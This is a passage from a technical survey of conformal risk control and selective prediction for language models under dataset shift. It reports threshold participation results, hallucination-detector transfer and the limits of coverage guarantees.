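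With three uncertainty scores, both the ordinary and the weighted thresholds had an average recall close to the target, but recall varied much less with the weighted threshold as the mixture changed. This was a favourable test, since trivia and mathematics are easy to tell apart and the source contained plenty of both. False alarms also don't lower recall, so a detector that flagged every answer would have perfect recall.

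### Answering only when errors are rare enough

For a system that gives one answer or abstains, the natural target is the error rate among the answers it gives. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, cap this rate at 10%. For each possible threshold, they count the errors among the graded questions the model would answer and compute a 95% upper confidence limit on the true error rate. They then choose the threshold that lets the model answer the most questions with this limit at or below 10%. If no threshold qualifies, the model abstains on every question.

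They compared four ways of setting the threshold for a new domain. *Source only* uses graded source questions, *weighted* reweights them by an estimated density ratio, *target only* uses graded target questions, and *combined* pools the two sets. The table gives *participation*, the percentage of target questions answered, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The source is MMLU-Pro, which has ten-option questions on many subjects, and the target is ARC Challenge, a set of four-option school science questions.

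| Strategy | 0 target labels | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 28.8 | 28.8 | 28.7 | 28.7 | 28.7 | 28.8 |
| Weighted | 37.8 | 37.8 | 37.7 | 37.7 | 37.7 | 37.7 |
| Target only | 0 | 0 | 27.7 | 55.9 | 68.2 | 70.4 |
| Combined | 28.8 | 32.7 | 33.7 | 35.8 | 38.6 | 41.7 |

Weighting raised participation by nine points without any target labels, and did better than using 50 target labels alone. With 100 or more target labels, including the source data made the results worse. Pooling kept participation low because the harder MMLU-Pro questions still made up part of the sample.

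In the judge study, 16 target labels were enough to fit a useful temperature, but certifying an error limit takes more labels. With 25 answers and no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 11.3%. The limit first falls below 10% at 29 answers, all correct, which explains the zeros in the table.

The table does not give error rates, and higher participation is useful only if errors stay below 10%. They probably did here, because the source thresholds were more cautious than one fitted on ARC itself. With that ARC threshold, the same model answered 69.5% of the questions and got 6.7% of those wrong. Moving from easy questions to hard ones is riskier. Salem and colleagues used another model's scores to separate easy ARC questions from hard ones, then fitted a threshold for Qwen3-4B on the easy ones. When they applied it to the hard ones, the error rate was 23.3%.

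The gain from weighting is also specific to Llama. For Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, source-only participation on the same transfer was zero. Both models get more than 56% of MMLU-Pro questions wrong, and no useful share of their answers to those questions meets the 10% limit.

In the transfer from NQ Open to TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions with free-text answers, participation was zero for every strategy and number of target labels. Salem and colleagues attribute this to differences between the datasets, but that cannot fully explain it, because the target-only strategy uses no source data. More likely, even the most confident answers on TriviaQA contained too many errors, or the uncertainty score ranked answers poorly.

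A new prompt can also invalidate a threshold, and weights based on the questions cannot correct for that. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason before answering ARC questions, the error rate at its old threshold rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. For Llama and Gemma, the same change lowered the error rate to below 5%. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes the same limit of weighting for models that change their answers under pressure from others in a conversation.

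A threshold also fails if the score no longer ranks answers correctly. *RAGScope* (2026) fitted a hallucination detector on several data sources and applied it to a new one. The detector's average AUROC was 0.466, worse than guessing, while simpler signals that needed no fitting averaged 0.644. Detectors fitted on 50 labels from each new source reached 0.665, and 200 labels raised this to 0.685.

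A model can easily meet an error limit by abstaining on almost every question. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore also requires a minimum participation rate. The method uses graded source answers to check the error limit and ungraded target questions to estimate how many the threshold would let through. If the data are insufficient to support both requirements, the method certifies no threshold.

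Liu and colleagues could certify a threshold in 583 of 1,024 simulated settings with exact weights, but in only 8 with estimated weights. No certified threshold violated its guarantee in either case. In a test of the shift from SQuAD to NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, the method did not certify any threshold. According to a later estimate, none of the tested thresholds could meet the error limit while letting the model answer enough questions.

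### What coverage says about probabilities

A coverage guarantee holds on average, so it does not give the chance that a particular answer is right. Suppose a model returns every option for half of the questions and a single option for the other half. The full sets always contain the right answer, and the single options are right 80% of the time. Coverage is then 90%, but someone who acts only on the single options will be wrong 20% of the time, twice the 10% implied by the coverage.

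The coverage guarantee is also an average over possible source samples. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an unlucky sample can give a threshold with poor coverage. With 40 unweighted source questions, an 80% target and no tied scores, coverage has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points across samples. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* distinguishes this average guarantee from a guarantee that coverage reaches the target for most source samples, and notes that neither generally implies the other.

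Calibrated probabilities can provide coverage if the whole list of probabilities is calibrated, not just the top one. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) explains that adding the most likely options until their probabilities reach 90% then produces sets with the right coverage. Recovering probabilities from sets requires much more than average coverage. *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that sets with exact coverage for every input and at every level would reveal the probabilities. If the 70% set for a question were {A} and the 85% set were {A, B}, option B would have a 15% chance of being right. If coverage holds only on average, the 15-point difference applies to the questions as a group, not to this particular question.
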